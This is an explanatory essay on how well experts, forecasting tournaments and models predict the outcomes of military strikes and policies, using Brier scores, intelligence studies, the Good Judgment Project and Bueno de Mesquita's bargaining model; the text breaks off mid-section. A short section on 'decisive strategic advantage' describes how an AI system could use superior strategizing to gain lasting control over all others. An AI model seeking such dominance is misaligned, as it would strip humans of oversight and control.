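# How well experts and algorithms predict the consequences of wars and policies

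## What it means to forecast the consequences of a decision

A government that starts a war, raises a tariff or changes a benefit rule acts on a forecast of what will follow. Often the forecast is only an unwritten assumption in somebody's plan. Friedman recounts in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, senior members of the George W. Bush administration put little systematic effort into assessing the long-term risks. They assumed that the US military could easily stabilise the country after toppling Saddam Hussein.

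Researchers study such forecasts by asking people to state probabilities and then checking how often the events happen. They have done this with officials, academic experts and amateurs in forecasting tournaments, and they test statistical models and AI systems in much the same way. Their main scoring rule comes from meteorology, where forecasters learn the outcome within a day or so. The outcomes of wars and policies take longer to learn. Decision-makers also want to know what would have happened if a government had chosen differently, which nobody can observe.

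### Four questions about one decision

When a government is deciding whether to bomb a rival's nuclear site, a forecaster might try to predict whether the government will strike, what the bombs will do to the site, how the target and others will react, or how the outcome will differ from what would have happened without a strike. People easily confuse these questions, and a good record on one doesn't guarantee a good record on the others.

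Forecasting whether a government will strike means predicting what its leaders will decide. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to attack when they expected the target to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Their results went against the common view that fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation holds attackers back. But according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, such fears did matter in some cases. The United States did not attack Chinese and North Korean plants partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe, and India called off a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly for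 fear of condemnation. Both findings could be right, since a fear can influence a few decisions without producing a pattern across all of them.

Even the direct effect of a strike can be hard to predict, and it can stay unclear for months afterwards. Israel visibly destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011), which examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, found that the peacetime raids delayed the target's programme only modestly and that wartime raids often missed, sometimes because the attacker did not know where the important sites were. The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran at the end of February 2026. In June, the UN's nuclear watchdog had made no major change to its assessment of Iran's nuclear programme and was still asking Tehran to explain what had happened to its enriched uranium, according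 to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran’s nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026). In August, the experts in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) described key sites as badly damaged but warned that Iran might still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing.

A second-order effect is a consequence of the reactions to an action rather than of the action itself. After the Osirak raid, France, which had supplied the reactor, refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme any further. *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) suggests that Iran probably learned from the raid not to keep its nuclear plants in one place. Second-order effects can be intended or unintended, since the French refusal suited Israel but the Iranian dispersal did not. Direct effects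 can also be unintended, such as the deaths of ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian in the raid. US Air Force doctrine treats these as separate distinctions and tells planners to consider both direct and indirect effects, whether intended or unintended. *It’s the Effect, Stupid*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives the example of bombing a bridge, which might slow an enemy force and might also enrage the people who live nearby.

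The conditions that help a decision achieve its direct effect can also provoke worse reactions. Kreps and Fuhrmann found that strikes on nuclear programmes had delayed them when the attacker acted well before any nuclear threat was imminent. Strikes at that stage also have the weakest justification under international law, and other states are most likely to condemn them.

The hardest comparison to settle is with what would have happened without a strike, as with Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability a decade later. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, the raid achieved Israel's stated aim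 but could count as a strategic failure for its longer-term security. A firm verdict would require knowing what Saddam Hussein would have done with an intact reactor.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a 30% chance of building a nuclear bomb within ten years if someone attacks it. That figure alone is no reason to attack or to refrain. The attack lowers the risk if the chance without it is 50%, but raises the risk if that chance is 20%. A causal forecast estimates how much the action itself would change the outcome. A conditional forecast gives only the probability of the outcome in cases where a government does act, and those cases may differ from the rest in ways the attack did not cause.

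### Base rates and baselines

Most careful forecasts begin with a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred. In early 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes by states on nuclear facilities since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007. To calculate a base rate from that count, a forecaster also needs the number of comparable cases.

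That choice changes the estimate a great deal. Fuhrmann's chapter describes seven other pairs of states in which one seriously considered attacking the other's nuclear plants before the target had a bomb, but held back. The Kennedy administration weighed strikes on China, for instance, and the Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant. Among governments that seriously considered an attack, then, about two in nine went ahead. Dividing instead by the 71 calendar years from 1941 to 2011 gives a rate of just under 3% a year. The higher figure suits a forecaster who knows that a cabinet is debating a raid, and the lower one suits a forecaster who knows only the date. Two in nine is probably too high, since the count omits any plans that stayed secret.

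A baseline is a simple rule, such as always predicting "no change", that a forecaster must beat to show skill. Someone who predicted every January from 1941 to 2011 that no nuclear facility would be struck in peacetime that year would have been right 69 times out of 71, or 97% of the time, without any knowledge of current events. A forecaster's accuracy is therefore hard to judge without knowing how a simple rule would have done on the same questions.

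### Scoring a probability

Good probability forecasts have two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the things given a 70% chance occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella. If the forecaster instead says "95%" before every wet day and "85%" before every dry day, the forecasts discriminate perfectly but are poorly calibrated, and people who take them at face value will carry an umbrella on dry days too.

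The usual way to put both into one number is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Weather forecasters at the time had a habit of hedging to suit whatever scoring system their employer used, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give them no reason to. In its modern form it is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

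B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. (Brier added up the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so the scores in the original paper run from 0 to 2. The figures below are halved to match modern usage.)

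In Brier's example, a forecaster made ten forecasts and it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.095, an error about 55% smaller than the 0.21 from saying "30%" every time. Brier pointed out that nobody knows in advance that it will rain three times in ten. A forecaster relying on past climate records might have said "20%" every time and scored 0.22. A base rate calculated after the fact is therefore slightly harder to beat than any available at the time.

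A hypothetical example shows the effect of overconfidence. Three people forecast many events, 60% of which happen, and each person uses a single probability for all of them.

| Stated probability | Score when the event happens (60% of cases) | Score when it does not (40% of cases) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

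The person who says 90% leans the right way and still does worse than the one who shrugs and says 50%. A little algebra shows where the points go. If events happen with frequency f and the forecaster always says p, the average score is

f(1 − f) + (p − f)²

The first term is 0.24 for all three people. The second term, the penalty for bad calibration, is 0.09 for the person who says 90%, 0.01 for the person who says 50%, and zero for the person who says 60%. This penalty is smallest when p equals f, so forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

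Scoring below 0.24 requires discrimination, the ability to tell more likely events from less likely ones. Suppose half of these events have a 90% chance of happening and the other half a 30% chance, which still averages 60%. A forecaster who can tell the halves apart and gives those probabilities scores 0.15. If the same forecaster overstates both chances, as 100% and 80%, the forecast still ranks the events correctly, but the score rises to 0.28, which is worse than the 0.24 from forecasting 60% for every event.

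Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. The person who ruled out a nuclear-site strike every January would have scored about 0.03, far better than anyone in the table, because such strikes are rare. It is fairer to compare two forecasters' scores on the same questions, or to compare each forecaster's score with a baseline for the questions they answered.

### Why one outcome settles so little

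Friedman shows how hard it is to call a single judgment right or wrong with the example of a general who estimates a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses it. The general may have misjudged the odds or may just have been unlucky, since even perfectly calibrated generals lose three in ten such battles. Over ten battles at 70% each, a perfectly calibrated general would have less than a 5% chance of winning four or fewer, so a critic could reasonably question the judgment of a general with that record.

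A single outcome is still weak evidence about a forecast. Suppose one adviser gives an event a 90% chance and another gives it 60%. If the event does not happen, that result was four times as likely under the second forecast as under the first. If it does happen, it was only 1.5 times as likely under the first as under the second. A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecaster said 0% or 100%.

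Strikes on nuclear sites, like most events in national security, are too rare to provide a long run of similar cases. Researchers therefore pool a forecaster's judgments on many subjects. This measures the forecaster's general reliability, but how far to trust that person's 70% forecast about a particular strike is a further inference.

A forecast can be scored only if it gives a probability, a deadline and a clearly defined event. Fuhrmann and Kreps wrote in 2012 that the lack of past wars between Iran and either Israel or the United States "substantially decreases the likelihood" of an attack, though they added that a raid might still happen. Both countries were bombing Iran by 2026, but this doesn't make the 2012 statement right or wrong, because it gave no probability or deadline. As a general claim about pairs of states, it could be tested across many pairs. A forecast about Iran that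 could be scored is "a 10% chance that Israel or the United States bombs an Iranian nuclear facility before the end of 2013." A forecast that a strike will "work" can't be scored until someone defines success, perhaps as a delay of two years in producing enough uranium for a weapon.

Forecasts that use verbal probabilities can be checked only roughly, because the words don't specify a number. When officials in Friedman's surveys called a statement "almost certain", it was false 32% of the time. How far off they were depends on the probability they had in mind, although it is hard to think of an ordinary meaning of "almost certain" that would include 68%.

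### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the most extreme result that better planning might bring. It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow "complete world domination", as quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023). The actor with that lead, whether a state, a company or an AI system, could gain lasting control over all others. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether a technology provides such a lead depends on the period, since one that could have let someone conquer the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. It also notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because the winner may have to be safe from any present or future attack.

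Forecasting accuracy affects a strategic lead because a planner chooses among actions by their predicted consequences. A government that would bomb a site only if the chance of success were above 75% will choose wrongly if its advisers say 90% and the true figure is 60%. If they had said 70%, the forecast would still have been inaccurate, but the government would have chosen correctly. Better forecasts therefore give a planner more power when they change its decisions, even if it has no more money or weapons than before. *Scenarios and branch points* defines such a lead more narrowly, as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by an opponent, and a planner would have to foresee those moves to prepare for them. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, lists "strategizing", the ability to reach distant goals and overcome opposition, among the powers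 that might let an AI take control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expresses more doubt that anyone will get so far ahead, but it lists much better strategic decision-making, alongside new kinds of weapons, as something that could undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent.

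## How accurately officials, experts and tournament forecasters judge geopolitical odds

### Overconfidence among national security officials

The largest public collection of probability judgments by national security officials comes from surveys that Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, ran between 2015 and 2023. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports 63,130 judgments that 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partner countries made while attending four military education programmes, including the US National War College. Nearly three quarters of the officials were serving officers, and the rest were civilians. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

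Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When officials answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have gotten by answering "50%" every time, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.250.

The officials did know something, since they tended to give higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer.

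The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that the survey's statements were true. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions of this kind, they added up to 110%, and the sum exceeded 100% for 244 of the questions. This may be because people find it easier to imagine why a claim might be true than why it might be false. If the same bias affects planning, planners who ask whether a raid will succeed will get a more optimistic estimate than those who ask whether it will fail.

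A short warning helped somewhat. Friedman gave 689 randomly chosen officials a page, which took about two minutes to read, explaining that earlier groups had been far too sure of themselves. They averaged a score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 officials who did not see it (lower is better). Nearly all of the gain came from stating less extreme probabilities. The officials who read the page still scored worse than they would have by answering "50%" to every question. Each official took only one survey, so the study could not measure how long the effect lasts.

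These figures describe first impressions, because officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision and answered without the staff work that normally precedes one. Only 2,546 of the judgments, about 4%, were forecasts, and the rest concerned present facts. Officials were more overconfident on the forecasts, though Friedman notes that those questions may have been harder. Professional experience did not appear to reduce overconfidence, since 775 people recruited online who took one of the same surveys were about as overconfident as the officials.

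### Working analysts

Analysts writing real reports have a more mixed record. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011 in a division covering the Middle East and Africa. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts gave their forecasts numerical probabilities, such as a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

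The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. Someone who knew what share of the events would happen, and gave that figure every time, would have scored 0.240. The analysts' main fault was too little confidence, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes corrected most of this by treating 75% as 90% and 90% as 100%. This cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from about 13 percentage points to under 5, although they chose these substitutions after seeing the outcomes.

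It is unclear how hard the questions were. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, pointed out that 96% of the forecasts covered less than a year and that over half scored 0 or 0.01, as near-certain forecasts do when they prove right. Experts rated the questions' difficulty only after learning the answers. A question about a deadly clash between China and Japan looks easy once the deadline has passed without one, even if one nervous junior officer could have started it.

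Mandel and Barnes examined a larger set of forecasts in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017) and could score 2,013 of them. These were again accurate and underconfident, and the analysts did equally well on the key judgments that their reports highlighted. This only partly answers the objection, since important questions can be easy. The Canadian unit may also be unusual. Mandel and Irwin observe in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021) that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy.

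American estimates of which countries would seek nuclear weapons started badly and then improved. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, checked 199 judgments about foreign governments' nuclear intentions, made between 1957 and 1966, and found close to 80% of them correct. Accuracy rose from 39% in 1957 to 56% in 1958 and 92% in 1960, according to Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*. In 1957 and 1958, only 6 of the 14 judgments that Miller coded as certain proved right, compared with 29 of 31 from 1960 onwards.

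Most of the early errors were false alarms, such as the expectation that West Germany would pursue a bomb. Miller concludes that the agencies learned from these failures. Their accuracy improved before the Kennedy administration made proliferation a priority, and the estimates did not become vaguer, so the analysts didn't improve just by avoiding clear claims. However, the sample for the bad years is only 43 judgments, and a good share of the errors could have come from one mistaken belief, that many rich countries would want the bomb. The record is still encouraging about longer forecasts because the estimates covered the next ten years by default, although some of the judgments concerned a government's current intentions.

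Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, found much lower accuracy in 99 forecasts from 41 US intelligence reports. Events that seemed, from the reports' wording, to have around a 70% chance happened only a third of the time. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", so Stastny and Lehner had five experienced analysts read them and infer the probabilities. On about a quarter of the questions with more than one reader, the inferred probabilities differed by 50 percentage points or more.

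Stastny and Lehner also posted the questions on a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where staff traded contracts for points instead of money. The market's probabilities missed the outcomes by an average of 30 percentage points, compared with 42 for the reports. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, Mandel (2019) objected that the readers' own opinions had influenced how they interpreted the reports. Each reader had given a personal forecast just before inferring the report's forecast, and the two were strongly correlated. The personal forecasts were about as accurate as the market, with a Brier score of 0.194 against 0.188, so the trial doesn't show that trading improved on individual judgment.

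Forecasting the same low probability for every event would have beaten both. According to Stastny and Lehner's calibration figures, about 18 of the 99 events happened, so a constant forecast of 18% would have scored roughly 0.15. Nobody could have known that rate beforehand, but even a constant 30% would have scored about 0.16. (The comparison is approximate, since Mandel's averages give more weight to questions with more readers.) Only the forecasts that readers made after finishing the reports matched the 18% baseline, scoring 0.150. In 37 cases the readers moved away from the report's apparent conclusion, and in 32 of those they became more accurate, so the evidence in the reports apparently helped them more than the reports' forecasts did.

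Different working conditions probably explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Friedman's officials gave quick answers to questions someone else had picked. The Canadian analysts chose which claims to make, took time over them and had to defend them to a manager. A correction that helps one group can harm the other. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, worry that blanket warnings against overconfidence will make underconfident analysts even vaguer. Friedman's two-minute page improved the officials' scores but would probably have worsened the Canadians'.

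### Tetlock's experts

Academic and professional experts had already done poorly in the best-known study in the field, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts. The experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, according to Collins's notes on the book, *Expert Political judgment*. For example, a government might lose, keep or gain strength at the next election, or economic growth might fall below, within or above a given range.

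*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same, and that formal statistical models beat every group of people. In the interview *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock says that events the experts called 85% likely happened about 65% to 70% of the time. He adds that specialists were not appreciably more accurate than educated people who followed the news.

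The experts' style of thinking mattered more to their accuracy than their credentials or politics. Those Tetlock called hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to many subjects, did worse than chance. Those he called foxes, who drew on many sources and doubted themselves more, beat chance and sometimes beat the "more of the same" rule.

Tetlock rejects the common reading of his study as proof that experts are useless. The experts answered anonymously and had little reason to fear embarrassment. They also did worst when forecasting over long periods, often five years or more. In Mandel and Barnes's comparison, the Canadian analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, while those of the best forecasters in Tetlock's sample explained about 20%. Some of that gap must come from the Canadian analysts' shorter time horizons and possibly easier questions.

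### How the Good Judgment Project won

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament between five university-based teams. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It recruited more than two thousand volunteers with university degrees through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. It assigned most of them at random to different working conditions, which let the team measure how much each condition helped.

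*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports results for the first two years and 199 questions. The table shows average Brier scores for the second year, halved to fit the 0-to-1 scale used above.

| Second-year group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
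| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Everyone's forecasts became more accurate as the deadline approached, which suggests that much apparent foresight is up-to-date information. In the first week, people working alone without training scored only a little better than they would have by always answering "50%".

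About 45 minutes of training taught forecasters to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. In the middle two weeks of a question, it lowered error scores by 8% for people working alone and 12% for teams. The benefit lasted through a season of eight months or more, but it was small and uneven. In the first week, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones.

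Working in a team helped more. Members shared news articles and criticised each other's reasoning on a website, and their middle-period scores were about a fifth lower (lower is better) than those of people working alone. In the first year, Mellers and colleagues also let some forecasters see the spread of other people's estimates without talking to them. These forecasters were more accurate than people working alone but less accurate than teams, so discussion improved accuracy more than seeing others' estimates did.

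The biggest gap in accuracy was between the superforecasters and everybody else. After the first year, the project put its 60 most accurate forecasters, the top 2%, into five teams. They did not slip back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if luck had produced their first-year scores. Their middle-period score was a third lower than that of ordinary trained teams. Talent explains part of the gap. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) links accuracy among 743 of the participants to cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness. But superforecasters also made 7.8 predictions per question, against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and worked with other superforecasters, so the gap reflects selection, effort and good teammates together.

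The last factor was aggregation, which means combining many forecasts into one. The project's algorithm gave extra weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the average further from 50%. Tetlock explains this adjustment with the example of five advisers who each say 70% based on different evidence. Together they know more than any one of them, so the combined probability should be higher, and the project's formula turned 70% into roughly 85%. Moving from 70% to 85% improves the average Brier score only if such events happen more than 77.5% of the time, and worsens it if they happen less often. Mellers and colleagues credit the algorithms with part of the victory but leave the size of that gain to other papers.

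These methods did not prevent surprises. On 1 September 2011 the project's forecasters began estimating the chance that a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian before the end of the year. The best forecasters started at the base rate, about 20%, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The killing counted as a "yes", and trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than untrained people working alone.

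It is less clear whether superforecasters beat professional analysts. Tetlock and Mellers cite second-hand evidence, a *Washington Post* column, that the tournament's best methods outperformed the intelligence agencies' own forecasts. They also say that their best teams scored about as well as the Canadian analysts over similar periods. The tournament's questions may have been harder, though, in which case an equal score would mean greater skill. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers chose questions to which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%.

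### How many questions were about consequences?

Very few of the tournament questions asked what would follow from a decision. Mellers and colleagues write that most of the 199 had two possible outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. The rest had three to five outcomes or were conditional, asking for the probability of an event under each of two circumstances. They don't say how many were conditional. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. Tetlock recalls that the longest forecasts in his work for the agency looked 18 to 24 months ahead.

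Some of Friedman's forecasting questions came closer to the consequences of a policy. Officials estimated the chances that Iraqi forces would retake Ramadi or Mosul within six months, and that more than ten American soldiers would die fighting ISIS in the same period. These questions covered the direct results of a campaign already under way, but not how the outcome would have differed without it.

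Intelligence analysts make conditional forecasts, but researchers have mostly left them unscored. Mandel and Barnes sorted 3,881 judgments from the Canadian reports and classed about 580 (15%) as conditional ("if X happens, then Y is likely"). The analysts put numbers only on their unconditional forecasts, so Mandel and Barnes excluded the conditional ones. Those would have been hard to score anyway, because no one can check a forecast of what follows from X unless X happens.

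Researchers can also lose second-order effects when they turn a report into a question with a clear answer. Stastny and Lehner illustrate their method with an invented passage where analysts warn that one armed group might confront another's militia and provoke a violent response that leads to widespread fighting. Their question from this passage asks only whether a lethal confrontation between the two groups will occur by a certain date. A forecaster could answer that well from the base rate of past clashes, without knowing how either side would react to a provocation.

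The interviewer in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* asked whether someone deciding how much effort to put into an election should ask superforecasters to compare the odds of war with Iran under Donald Trump and under another candidate. Tetlock thought this was possible in principle but advised against it with the existing set-up, because it would need a dedicated group of good forecasters with varied political views and he did not think one existed.

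## Predicting what the other side will do

Second-order effects, such as France's refusal to help Iraq after the Osirak raid, depend on other people's decisions. Forecasting them often means predicting several decisions in a row, and the uncertainty builds up. Suppose a plan works only if a rival, the rival's patron and a neutral neighbour all respond as expected. If each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, the plan has a 51% chance of working. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, point to evidence that people treat their best guesses about the early steps as certainties, which would make this plan look much safer than it is.

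### Experts, novices and guessing

Green and Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, tested how well people predict decisions in eight real conflicts. These included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a dispute over water between countries preparing for war. They chose obscure cases or disguised them so that nobody would already know the outcome. Each participant read a description and picked one decision from a list of three to six.

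Experts in conflict, in forecasting or in the relevant field got 32% of their 106 forecasts right. University students got 29% of their 169 right, and random guessing would have scored 28%. Experience did not help, since experts with less than five years of it were right 36% of the time and the others 29%. Green and Armstrong report that the experts were nevertheless confident. The 77 people whom the researchers surveyed before giving talks on the subject expected experts to get 45% right.

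Accuracy varied widely between cases. Experts were right 73% of the time about the nurses' dispute, but none of the eight who forecast the takeover got it right. Many of them seem to have shared an expectation that fitted one case and failed in another, so they probably weren't guessing at random. With only eight conflicts, the average depends heavily on which ones the researchers picked. Without the nurses' dispute, the experts' average would fall from 32% to 26%.

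The study also provides little evidence about war. Only the water dispute involved countries, and four of the eight experts who forecast it were right. Disguising the cases stopped people from remembering the answer, but it also stopped specialists from using what they knew about particular leaders. The experts answered by email and may have spent very little time on the task. Since participants mostly picked a single answer, the results measure how often they were right but not how well they judged probabilities.

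### Analogies and role play

Green and Armstrong hoped that people would predict better if they imagined 100 similar situations and guessed how many would end in each way. Students who did this got 33% right, the same as students who picked the outcome they thought most likely.

Asking experts for real cases worked better. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tested a method in which an expert lists past conflicts that resemble the new one, rates how similar each is, and notes which of the possible decisions its outcome matches. An administrator then uses these notes to make a forecast, for instance by choosing the outcome of the most similar case. These forecasts were right 46% of the time, against 32% for experts using unaided judgment. Experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one reached 60%. Their higher accuracy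 may partly be because familiar kinds of conflict are easier to predict as well as easier to match to past cases.

The most accurate method was simulated interaction, which used students instead of experts. Each student takes the role of one party, reads about the situation and then negotiates or argues with the others until they reach a decision, which serves as the forecast. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) compared this method with forecasts by game theorists, who study how each side's best choice depends on what the others choose. Across eight conflicts, the 105 simulations were right 62% of the time, and the game theorists' 102 forecasts were right 31% of the time. Students working alone did about as well as the game theorists.

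Role play may help because the people playing each side respond to each other. Someone predicting alone has to imagine every offer and counter-offer, and Green and Armstrong suspect that most conflicts are too complicated for that.

Researchers have disagreed about whether the comparison was fair to game theory. The first study, Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), found that game theorists beat unaided judgment, but not role play, on six conflicts. Armstrong argued in a comment on that study, *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), that flaws in the design had favoured the game theorists and that their lead might be an illusion. Green tested the opposite complaint, that the choice of conflicts had put game theorists at a disadvantage, by adding three conflicts of kinds they preferred. In the resulting set of eight, their lead over unaided students disappeared.

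This answers part of the complaint, but Green and Armstrong were testing a method they favoured on cases they had collected themselves. The 105 simulations also replayed the same eight conflicts, so they provide much less evidence than 105 separate conflicts would. The gap between 31% and 62% is too large to dismiss, but it is unclear how much of it would remain in an international crisis. In a crisis, the role-players would depend on an analyst's description of what each government wants, and any mistake in it would carry over into the simulation.

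### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has spent decades predicting negotiations with a computer model instead of role-players. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) describes the original version, which needs three numbers for each player: its current position on a numerical scale, its potential influence, and its salience, meaning how high a priority the issue is for that player. Experts on the country or subject usually supply these numbers.

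In *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, Scholz, Calbert and Smith work through one of Bueno de Mesquita's examples, in which ten European countries negotiated how many years to wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. The last column below multiplies each country's influence by its salience and adds up the results.

| Preferred delay | Countries | Combined weight |
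|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Germany, Netherlands, Denmark, Luxembourg | 24.8 |
| 7 years | Belgium, Greece, Ireland | 9.3 |
| 10 years | France, Italy, United Kingdom | 33.6 |

The model breaks the negotiation into contests between pairs of countries. Suppose Germany considers pressing the United Kingdom to accept four years. Every country backs whichever of the two positions is closer to its own, except the three in the middle, which count for neither side. Germany's chance of winning an open contest is its side's share of the remaining weight, 24.8 out of 58.4, or 42%.

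The United Kingdom might also give in without a contest, though this is less likely the more it cares about the issue. Its salience is 90 out of 100, so the model puts the chance at 10%. That raises Germany's overall chance of getting its way to 48%. If the United Kingdom challenges Germany instead, the same calculation puts the United Kingdom's chance of getting its way at 66%.

Germany then compares the value of a challenge with the value of leaving the United Kingdom alone:

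E = s[P × U(win) + (1 − P) × U(lose)] + (1 − s) × U(win) − U(no challenge)

Here, s is the opponent's salience as a fraction, P is the chance of winning an open contest, and each U is the value the challenger puts on an outcome. If Germany does nothing, the United Kingdom may stay where it is or move towards the middle of the group, so U(no challenge) averages the values of both outcomes. Germany challenges if E is above zero.

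The computer does this for every pair, from both sides' points of view. If both countries expect to gain from a challenge, they clash. If only one does, the other moves part or all of the way toward its position, and if neither does, nothing changes. Each country accepts the strongest demand it faces or, among equally strong ones, the demand that moves it least. The computer then runs another round from the new positions. When the bargaining ends, the predicted settlement is the weighted median, the position with half the weight on either side.

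For the car standards, Bueno de Mesquita's published forecast was 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the talks ran slightly longer. The countries settled on 8.83. The average of their starting positions, weighted by influence and salience, was 7.4 years, so the model's bargaining steps improved the forecast in this case.

### How accurate is the model?

The best-known evidence for Bueno de Mesquita's model is an evaluation by Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, who found the model accurate about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita puts the number of cases at more than 1,700. Feder, quoted by the Hoover Institution, described a test on "scores of issues" with forecasts made before the events. Feder had run the model himself well over a thousand times, according to Science News' *Mathematical Fortune-Telling*.

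The 90% figure by itself is weak evidence for the model. Bueno de Mesquita concedes that most published assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy. Green pointed out that the analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that this figure referred only to the general direction of the outcome, and that the model predicted the exact result about 60% of the time, twice as often as the analysts. This comparison is a better argument for the model, but outsiders can't check it.

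Tetlock also objected that the questions might have been easy, like predicting no rain in Phoenix, and that a simple average of expert opinions might have done just as well. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, answered the first objection with a list of the CIA's questions, such as who would replace Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. These don't look easy, but the CIA still keeps the dates of the forecasts secret, and the outcome of a coup is much easier to predict on its third day than on its first.

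To answer the second objection, he compared a newer version of the model with simple rules. The newer version adds a number for each player's willingness to compromise, and its players are unsure whether an opponent would fight back.

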